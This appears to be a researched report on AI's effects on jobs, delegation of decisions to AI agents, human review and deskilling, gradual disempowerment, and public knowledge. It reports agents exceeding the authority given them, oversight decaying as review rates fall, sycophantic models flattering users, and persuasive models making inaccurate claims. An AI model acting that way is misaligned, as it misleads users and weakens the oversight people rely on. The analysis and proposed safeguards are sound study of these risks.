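Retraining is the most popular of these and has a disappointing average record. In a large randomised trial of the main US programmes, Fortson and colleagues (2017) found that people offered money for training earned no more after 30 months than people offered only help from job counsellors. Programmes that select applicants carefully and train them for jobs that local employers need to fill have done much better. Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found earnings gains of roughly 10% to 40%, though it is unclear whether a programme built for low-paid 25-year-olds would work for 55-year-old accountants. The gains also may not last. Benjamin Hyman found in 2018 that workers retrained after losing jobs to imports earned about $50,000 more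 in total over ten years, but their annual advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. People would need to retrain more than once during a twenty-year interim.

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they accept a lower-paid job. Under the US scheme, someone who had earned $48,000 and took a job at $36,000 could claim half the $12,000 difference each year, for up to two years and up to a total of $10,000. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers just above and just below the minimum age of 50. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the extra taxes they paid and benefits they no longer claimed covered the scheme's cost. Wage insurance fits the present evidence well, because older workers are having the most trouble getting back to work and many take a pay cut when they do. Infobae reports that about 49% of long-serving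 workers who lost jobs in 2023–2025 and found full-time work again earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. But wage insurance only helps people who find another job, so it would do little if employment suddenly collapsed. The US scheme was part of a programme for workers harmed by trade, which stopped admitting new groups in 2022. An AI version would have to avoid asking people to prove that AI took their job.

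Unemployment insurance works best when many people lose their jobs at once, because it pays out automatically and legislators can extend it quickly, as they did in the pandemic. Most US states pay for up to 26 weeks, which is long enough for an ordinary job search but not for a worker whose occupation is disappearing. Extending the payments would help support that worker's household, but it wouldn't make the worker more likely to find a new job.

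Taxes can affect how much firms automate. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, but equipment and software at about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. A firm could therefore gain from replacing a worker with a machine that was no more productive. Governments also have a fiscal reason to narrow this gap. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 50%, the wage tax base would shrink by a sixth relative to the economy, just as more people needed help.

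Heavier taxes on capital discourage investment, and in Korinek and Suh's model investment allows wages to recover from automation. A punitive tax on AI could therefore prolong the Engels' pause it was meant to prevent. Cutting taxes on labour is safer because it makes people cheaper to employ without making machines more expensive, but the government has to replace the lost revenue. Taxing unusually high profits would probably discourage investment less than taxing every machine. A state that relied mainly on capital for revenue would need its workers less, which could eventually weaken their political influence.

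A universal payment suits a future with much faster economic growth. At $25,000 a person, the 2033 level of Plan A's dividend, it would cost more than a quarter of current US output. The country could afford that if output were doubling every year, but at ordinary growth rates it would mean more than doubling federal spending. It makes sense to prepare the means of paying such a dividend in case displacement is sudden, but not to start paying it because AI might one day make it affordable.

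None of these policies is aimed at people starting their careers, who the evidence indicates are harmed first. A graduate who has never had a job has no lost wage to insure, usually can't claim unemployment benefit, and may already have more training than employers want. A government could pay firms to hire and teach beginners, though much of the money would go to firms that would have hired them anyway. The spending would be reasonable where firms train too little because rivals can poach the people they train. If Lambert and Schindler are right about remote work, a cheaper remedy is for employers to bring new staff into the office more often and give managers time to teach them.

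## Handing decisions to AI step by step

Delegation means giving an AI system the authority to make or carry out decisions that people made before. An employer can do this without dismissing anyone. For example, an insurance clerk who used to judge claims may keep the job but spend the day approving an AI system's decisions. Delegation usually happens in small steps, each of which saves somebody time. Over twenty years, these steps could add up to a transfer of authority that nobody would have accepted all at once, and some of them are much harder to reverse than to take.

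### From advice to unreviewed action

Suppose an insurer starts by using AI only for advice. The system summarises each claim and recommends a payment, and a clerk decides. She works faster, and may be reminded of a clause she had forgotten. The insurer formally keeps its oversight, because a person still makes every decision, but she now starts from the machine's answer instead of the evidence. Stopping is easy at this stage, since the staff still know how to do the work. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions that her endoscopy unit at Stanford tried an AI system for three months, saw no improvement in detecting bowel growths, and didn't continue with it.

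The insurer might next let the system prepare the payment and the letter, which go out once the clerk approves them. An AI system that carries out tasks rather than just answering questions is called an agent. The clerk can now get through several times as many claims. But a tired clerk will tend to approve, because approving takes one click while rejecting requires an explanation. Competition also makes this step hard to reverse. Once the insurer has promised customers an answer within a day, it would lose business to rivals if it went back to the old method.

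With later review, the agent pays claims immediately and clerks check some of them afterwards. Customers get their money in minutes, and the insurer can grow without hiring. But the insurer can no longer stop a mistake before it takes effect. That matters little for an overpayment, which the insurer can recover, but a great deal for a refusal that makes a patient miss an operation. Lost skill now makes it even harder to go back, because clerks who see only a sample of finished claims get little practice at deciding them, and new clerks may never learn how.

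When nobody reviews the agent's decisions, the insurer watches only totals such as costs and complaints. It saves the reviewers' wages, and its agent can bargain with a garage's agent faster than any person could follow. But nobody at the company can explain a particular decision, and a fault that harms few customers may never show up in the totals. By then the insurer's records, procedures and staffing probably all fit one supplier's system. If the supplier raises its price or changes the model, the insurer can resist only if another supplier offers something as good, and switching still wouldn't put people back in charge of the claims.

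An organisation can be at several of these stages at once. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) asked software developers how they use AI to check one another's code. About 79% had used it to understand a proposed change, a form of advice. Between 39% and 46% had used it to draft comments that a person then checked, and between 13% and 23% had let it comment on its own. Agents can also exceed the authority people have given them, as happened in several incidents in 2026.

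### How much can a person review?

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day. A reviewer who spends one minute on each can check 480 in eight hours, or 4.8%. Checking them all would take 21 reviewers working without breaks. If a proper check takes five minutes, one reviewer can check less than 1%.

A random sample of 480 decisions can still be used to estimate how often the agent goes wrong. If 1% of its decisions are mistaken, the sample will contain about five mistakes, enough to alert a manager. But sampling is a poor way to stop rare disasters. If ten of the day's decisions are disastrous, the sample has about a 39% chance of including any of them, and the reviewer will almost certainly miss most of them.

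Software companies are the best place to see how this works in practice, because they record every change and who checked it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

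Output did double among the 564 developers with enough months of data, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably doesn't account for all of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The company's total volume grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because more people were submitting changes. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to check.

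| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

People at this company were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the total number of changes had tripled. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many changes went unreviewed. Careful attention hardly grew, as the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approvals without comments roughly doubled.

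The effect on quality is less clear. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to fix a bug soon after merging AI-written code than to add a feature. This is evidence against a sudden decline in quality. Perhaps much of the old review was unnecessary, or the automated reviewers were good. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss slower harms, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also note that the company was an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

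The same company replaced one AI coding tool, Cursor, with another, Claude Code, within months, so it didn't depend on its first supplier. Giving up AI altogether would probably be harder. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and monthly spending on Claude Code had risen from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

Public code shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories related to AI development. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated that gap, so a few prolific people may have produced it. Among the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls fleet operators,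 the review rate fell below 30%. Their changes were reviewed less often than other people's even before agents existed, but the rate then was about 50%.

Developers don't seem to have planned this. Interviews in *Level Up!* suggest that people start using AI to review changes because the number of changes is growing, not the other way round. Each stage of delegation creates a reason for the next, because faster work produces a queue that only more automation can clear. An AI reviewer can at least look at every change. But if it uses the same model that wrote the change, or one trained in a similar way, the two may share blind spots, and a person has to know the work well to discover them.

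### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

The arithmetic so far holds only if reviewers recognise the mistakes they look at. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes this doubtful. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the extreme form "cognitive surrender". In their experiments, people answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants answered about 46% of questions correctly without help, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. In the first study, those who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80%. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its advice was wrong.

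Consulting the chatbot was still reasonable. On these figures, people with access would do better on average than people without it if the chatbot was right more than about 38% of the time. Someone whose assistant is right nineteen times in twenty gains a lot by trusting it. But an organisation that also counts that person as a check on the assistant has a problem, because the check is weakest when the assistant is wrong.

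Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that, across 1,372 participants and over 9,500 trials, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. If the insurer's reviewer did no better, she would see and overrule just under 1% of all mistakes (4.8% × 19.7%). This figure is a warning rather than an estimate, because a professional who knows that her job is to find errors should do better than a volunteer answering puzzles.

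Paying people to be accurate helps only partly. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a second 2026 experiment, in which researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. Participants with the chatbot answered 9% correctly, or 16% with a financial incentive, compared with 27% for people without AI. People without AI also admitted not knowing far more often, at 44%, compared with 3% for those with the chatbot and 8% for those with the chatbot and an incentive. Because the model was usually wrong, it is hard to describe the participants' trust as sensible delegation, although someone used to better chatbots might reasonably have expected this one to be good too.

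### Do people lose the skill?

A reviewer can also get worse at the work itself. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then did some examinations with it and others without it, depending on the date. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised by Zhou, compared only the examinations done without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

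Each of the 19 doctors had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. In 795 unassisted examinations before the change, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 28.4% of patients. In 648 unassisted examinations afterwards, they did so in 22.4%. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

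This is an early warning, not proof of lasting skill loss. The study compared different patients before and after, and it didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the time of year or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the result. The review found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians performed worse unaided after using AI.

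A Norwegian trial has since reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. After adjustment for differences among patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

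The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial could also have missed a small loss, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were still learning too, which could have hidden a loss.

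Even a real loss of skill wouldn't show that hospitals should refuse AI. A review of 44 randomised trials, which Zhou cites, found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If AI raises detection by 8 points when it is available, and skill loss lowers it by 6 points when it isn't, patients gain overall as long as doctors have AI for more than about 43% of examinations. Some trials in ordinary practice, including Zhou's, found no gain from AI, which would change this calculation. Skill loss matters most where people must take over suddenly and a failure would do great harm, as when a cyberattack disables every hospital's system in the same week.

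Both studies also concern doctors who had learned to work without AI. The Polish doctors averaged 28 years of experience, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies. In a long interim, many professionals will have used AI since their first day of training. Nobody has yet measured how well such people work alone. This question matters more because a doctor can recover a skill she once had more easily than she can learn one her hospital no longer teaches.

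### Gradual disempowerment

The insurer's clerks, the developers and the doctors each lose a little influence over one kind of decision. If such losses spread through a whole society, the result would be gradual disempowerment, even if no AI had tried to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that this could happen. It starts from the question of why the economy, culture and the state currently serve people tolerably well.

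Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on a less visible reason, which is that these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the population has to keep enough of it healthy, educated and willing to obey. If AI can do what people do, that need weakens, and so does the protection it gives people. We have never seen these systems work without people, so we can easily assume they would keep serving us even if they no longer needed us.

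Consumer spending is about 70% of American output, and people can spend mainly because they are paid to work, which provides about 60% of income. If AI replaced most labour, less money would reach ordinary households, and firms would have less reason to make what those households want. Firms would also let AI choose suppliers and investments, because a firm that insisted on close human oversight would be slower than its rivals. Employers also have a financial reason to prefer AI, since they pay social contributions for a person but not for an AI system. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, they stop learning it, which makes the expectation come true.

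Culture, in the broad sense of ideas, habits and art, has needed people to carry it. Harmful beliefs have often spread, but one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could create and pass on ideas among themselves, a belief could survive however much it harmed people. It could also change faster than people could learn to resist it. (AI's effect on what people believe is a large subject of its own.)

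The state's dependence on people is easiest to see in countries where oil revenue reduces it. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, and their governments can listen less to citizens because they need less tax from them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by taxes on AI companies to have similar incentives. AI could also staff the police and the army. Rulers know that human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Laws might grow too complicated for anyone to follow without AI, and a minister might formally decide on a policy that AI systems had proposed, drafted and interpreted.

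Each loss of human influence makes the next more likely. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying against limits on replacement. The state could tax those profits to support the people who lost their income, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living at a time when it needed them less. Kulveit and colleagues say that the fairness of the economy would then rest entirely on the good behaviour of the state.

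Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but can no longer change the direction of their society. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs, which could lead to extinction. They call either an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its introduction to the problem, *Gradual disempowerment*, says it is very unsure how likely any of these scenarios is.

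The extreme version can't happen within a long interim as defined here, because an economy that no longer needed human work would be far past Ord's threshold for transformative AI. As long as most people still have jobs, firms and governments still need them. The early part of the process can happen in the interim, with some groups losing their bargaining power and some offices losing the ability to work without AI. The interim is therefore less frightening than the full argument suggests, and it is also the best time to act, because people still have the influence to do so.

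### Why votes, warnings and choice may not be enough

The simplest objection is that people would keep their votes and their property. Most retired people, for example, do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. A population that owned shares in AI companies might remain rich even if it lost its wages.

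Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while important decisions moved to systems that neither voters nor ministers understood. A government able to predict and prevent protest would also risk less by ignoring voters. On property, they cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also have little control over a company if they can't judge what its managers are doing.

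These replies show that votes and property might fail to protect people, but not that they would. Norway was a working democracy before it found oil, and this probably explains much of its success. If so, the interim is the time to strengthen courts, legislatures and the ownership of assets, while governments still need their citizens. The pensioners are weaker evidence, because they live among workers who expect to retire one day and vote accordingly. Shares don't protect the many people who own none.

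Another hope is that well-aligned AI would warn us. 80,000 Hours lists this among the reasons for thinking the problem will solve itself. The argument is that if we avoid the other dangers of AI, advanced systems will help us with this one. They could certainly help, since a good forecasting system might detect that a ministry was losing its expertise years before the minister noticed.

But a warning helps only those who can act on it. A company's agent could truthfully tell the board that every firm in the industry was losing the ability to check its own work. The board might agree and still carry on, because the company would lose customers to competitors if it stopped alone. 80,000 Hours imagines directors who overrule their AI's strategy and watch the share price collapse. The AI in each example does what its owner asks, which is why Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual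 systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. Warnings would be most valuable to a government or an international body that could bind all the competitors. Before superintelligence, the advice would also be fallible, and the experiments on chatbots suggest that people would have trouble telling when it was wrong.

The most promising objection is that competition may not force full replacement. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the commercial cost of AI's errors, firms have their own reasons to keep humans in charge. People may prefer a human doctor or judge. Many institutions, such as courts and tax offices, have no competitors. The gains from AI are also uneven. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in newer code repositories, while the 12% gain in older ones could have been due to chance.

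Kulveit and colleagues answer that those who resist will eventually lose to those who don't, and that states face the same pressure from other states. This is too strong as a general law. Countries with strict labour laws have traded with countries without them for a century, and the strict ones are often richer. But this objection doesn't remove the concern, because people can lose a good deal of influence long before AI replaces them completely. A union whose members do 40% of the work can't stop the factory as it could when they did all of it. And an output target, without any threat from a rival, was enough to make the software company stop reviewing a third of its changes.

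Commercial caution therefore slows delegation where errors are visible and the firm bears the losses, but only weakly where the harm falls on outsiders or takes years to appear, like the shortage of experts that follows when firms stop training beginners.

### Safeguards and their limits

A named person should answer for what each agent does. This does more good when that person is the manager who sets the volume of decisions, chooses how many reviewers to employ and can switch the agent off, because that manager then has a reason to ask whether review still works. If the insurer instead names the clerk who has time to check 4.8% of the decisions, it has someone to blame, but the decisions are no safer. The rule doesn't depend on how the agent was built, so it can stay the same as the technology changes.

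Limits on an agent's authority let human reviewers concentrate on the decisions that need their attention. Suppose that 300 of the agent's 10,000 daily decisions are large or irreversible, such as refusing to pay for surgery. If the agent must wait for approval on those, the reviewer can spend a minute and a half on each and still check 30 of the rest at random. He et al. give similar advice for software: decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer look at. The limits need to be enforced technically, by withholding the passwords or funds an agent would need to exceed them. They also need to cap the total, because a thousand small payments can do as much harm as one large one.

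Managers will be tempted to raise the limits each year that nothing goes wrong. Kulveit and colleagues expect such restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs, the harder people will work to get round it. The restrictions would also work poorly if only a few countries adopted them. That is a reason to keep the limits few and attach them to decisions where almost everyone can see the danger.

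A manual fallback is a way of carrying on when the AI fails or its owner has to switch it off. If a clerk needs ten minutes to settle a claim from scratch, she can do 48 a day, so the insurer has to decide beforehand which 48 of the 10,000 come first. People must also practise working without the AI. The doctors in the Polish study continued to do some examinations without AI and their results still fell, which suggests that practice alone may not preserve a skill. Hospitals would do better to combine regular unassisted work with feedback on each doctor's results. Zhou describes a programme at her unit that already reports individual detection rates and helps doctors who find few growths. Regular unassisted work would mean examining some patients without AI so that doctors stay ready for an emergency, which is hard to justify if the AI is much better. Practice on recorded cases would avoid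 part of that problem.

All these safeguards can decay without anyone noticing, so somebody has to measure human influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much those systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. Some of these measures would be hard to define. For example, an executive who accepts an AI's recommendation may have thought hard about it or not at all, and nobody could tell which from the meeting minutes.

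Review rates are easier to collect, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* uses them as a stand-in for human attention. But a target for review rates alone would reward staff for approving decisions without comment, which can make an office look well supervised when hardly anyone is reading. A better test is to slip known mistakes into the queue and measure the share that reviewers catch, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto baggage scans. The insurer could multiply that share by the share of decisions its staff review and publish the result every year. A regulator could then see whether people were still catching one mistake in five or only one in a hundred, while the insurer still employed clerks who knew how to settle a claim.

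## What AI does to shared knowledge and public judgement

Voters, jurors and legislators can catch an AI system's mistakes only if they have some other way of finding out the facts. They need evidence that people on both sides of an argument can check, and sources that don't all make the same mistakes. AI could damage shared knowledge by making persuasion easier, by leaving most people dependent on a few models, and by giving answers that flatter each user or sound the same for everyone. It could also create a feedback loop in which AI-written text shapes what people believe and developers then train new models on what those people write.

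The same systems can also correct false beliefs and help people who disagree find common ground. The evidence for some of these benefits is about as good as the evidence of harm.

### Cheaper persuasion

Political campaigns used to need a person for each one-on-one conversation with a voter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a typical 14-minute conversation. The AI systems in the same experiments wrote about 1,800 words in a typical conversation, which costs pence. Anyone promoting a cause or a fraud can therefore hold conversations on a scale that once required a large staff.

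*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, examined what makes AI persuasive. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. On average they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation.

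Models that the researchers told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point, although many people fear personally targeted propaganda.

The more persuasive methods also tended to produce less accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Someone who stuck to the truth might therefore be almost as persuasive, though checking claims takes effort that a careless rival can skip.

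Persuasive AI won't stay confined to the best models. Researchers paired a small open-weight model with a second model that picked the draft reply that seemed most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model that small can run on a laptop, so safeguards at the large AI companies won't keep persuasive AI from people with bad intentions for long.

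The 2026 experiments compared AI with skilled people.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

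The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after a further eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the AI still led by 4.1 points. It lost that lead only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

Listeners were bad at noticing errors. Whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

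### From the laboratory to an election

In September 2026 the researchers questioned participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, about three times as much as canvassers did. Four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving.

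If a campaign got one voter in twenty to have such a conversation, the shift in average opinion across the electorate would be about 0.65 points on the 100-point scale at first and about 0.1 points after ten months. Some elections are close enough for a small shift just before the vote to matter. But agreeing more with a policy doesn't necessarily change how someone votes, and rival campaigns would be using AI too.

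Getting one voter in twenty to talk may be the hardest part, because few people will voluntarily spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot. The researchers paid their participants and did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. People's opinions also don't reliably predict what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), some of the same researchers found that AI could get people to sign real petitions, but that its effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated.

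We can infer even less about two decades. Someone who talks politics with an AI once a week for twenty years will have over a thousand conversations. The effects of these conversations can't simply add up on a 100-point scale, but they might reinforce one another, or people might become harder to persuade. Nobody has tested this. Over that period, people's everyday assistant probably matters more than a campaign's chatbot because they consult it willingly and often.

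### Relying on the same few models

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that about 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election.

If many people get their information from AI, a company's slant can reach them without anyone setting out to persuade. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

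People may not correct such a slant. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political proposals and could then edit a paragraph that a model had written from those views until it reflected their opinion. They changed the paragraph only 23% of the time, usually in minor ways. Some paragraphs may have been accurate already, but people who edit this rarely would let a good deal of slant through.

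Many people could also be wrong about the same thing at once. A crowd's average guess is often good because individual errors cancel out, but only if the errors are fairly independent. Suppose N forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Averaging their forecasts is then as good as averaging those of this many independent forecasters:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

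Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information as 3.6 independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A prediction market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone.

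Switching to another company's model may not help people avoid the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones.

That figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but a fair comparison would have people and models answer the same questions. More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions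 we choose.

Human forecasters don't seem to have picked up the models' errors so far. Spiro followed 179 questions on Metaculus that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than the true outcomes would explain. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users forecast much better than these models did, so they are among the people least likely to copy them.

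### Flattery and sameness

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people like to hear that they are right. A model trained this way may agree too readily and make users more confident in their views without giving them better reasons to hold them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one of the paper's two experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI. On seven-point scales, those who talked to a sycophantic version came away about one point surer than the others that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly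 and were keener to use it again, which gives companies a reason not to fix the problem.

However, the experiment compared the AI with one that flattered people less, so it doesn't show that people would have been better off without AI. A different experiment, by Conlon and Schwardmann, included a group without AI. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and recorded which way each person was leaning before any conversation. Their chatbot was sycophantic, raising far more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it pulled people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

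Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version that flattered people even more than the ordinary one did. It cancelled the moderating effect but didn't make choices more extreme than they were without AI, and people liked it less. The researchers also sent standard questions to 54 other models and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

Flattery seems to reduce the value of AI's advice more often than it makes the advice harmful. Personal quarrels may be an exception, because the AI gets only one side of the story and has few outside facts to correct it with.

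Making people's choices more alike is good if they were too far apart, but it could also reduce the variety of ideas in public debate. AI can help each person while making the group's ideas less varied. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from AI made individual stories better but also more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools six such results and finds that AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by about 0.86 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but six results are too few to establish its size.

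AI can also blunt what people argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Neutral answers were nearly 70% more common among those who relied heavily on AI. But only 27 people chose to rely on it heavily, and people without strong views may be more likely to let AI write for them. A second test avoided this problem by giving three models a set of student essays from 2021 along with an expert's comments. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions had, and in a more uniform direction. They changed the meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar.

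The best-known claim that different AI models give similar answers is weaker than it first looked. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and the answers seemed to fall into only two main kinds. They called this similarity an "Artificial Hivemind". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 other models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest used many different images, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

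Jiang's team had also judged similarity against answers to unrelated questions, which makes any two answers to the same question look alike. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison and still found an effect, though a smaller one. They also got more varied answers by changing the prompt, so some of the sameness is easy to remove. Neither team collected answers from people, so we don't know whether a human crowd would have thought of the river less often.

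### When models learn from what they told people

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot what she thinks of a new tax. The company trains its next model on many such conversations, and that model repeats the most popular opinion to her, which she shares. She takes this as independent confirmation, although her own opinion went into it. She then repeats her opinion more confidently, and the model after that learns from her again. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) points out that developers also increasingly train new models directly on AI-written text.

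Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, express the loop mathematically. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate some quantity, and all of them keep receiving new but imperfect evidence. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old opinions by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The group becomes certain of a false answer if:

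(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold the echoes grow exponentially, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. With 100 people and one AI, weights of 0.09 give a product of 0.81, so the echoes fade. Weights of 0.11 give 1.21, and after 20 round trips an old opinion counts about 45 times as much as it did at first.

The threshold looks easy to cross for an AI with hundreds of millions of users, although Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each opinion tends to fall as a group grows. Their model also assumes that nobody realises the AI's opinion contains their own, and it leaves out fact-checking.

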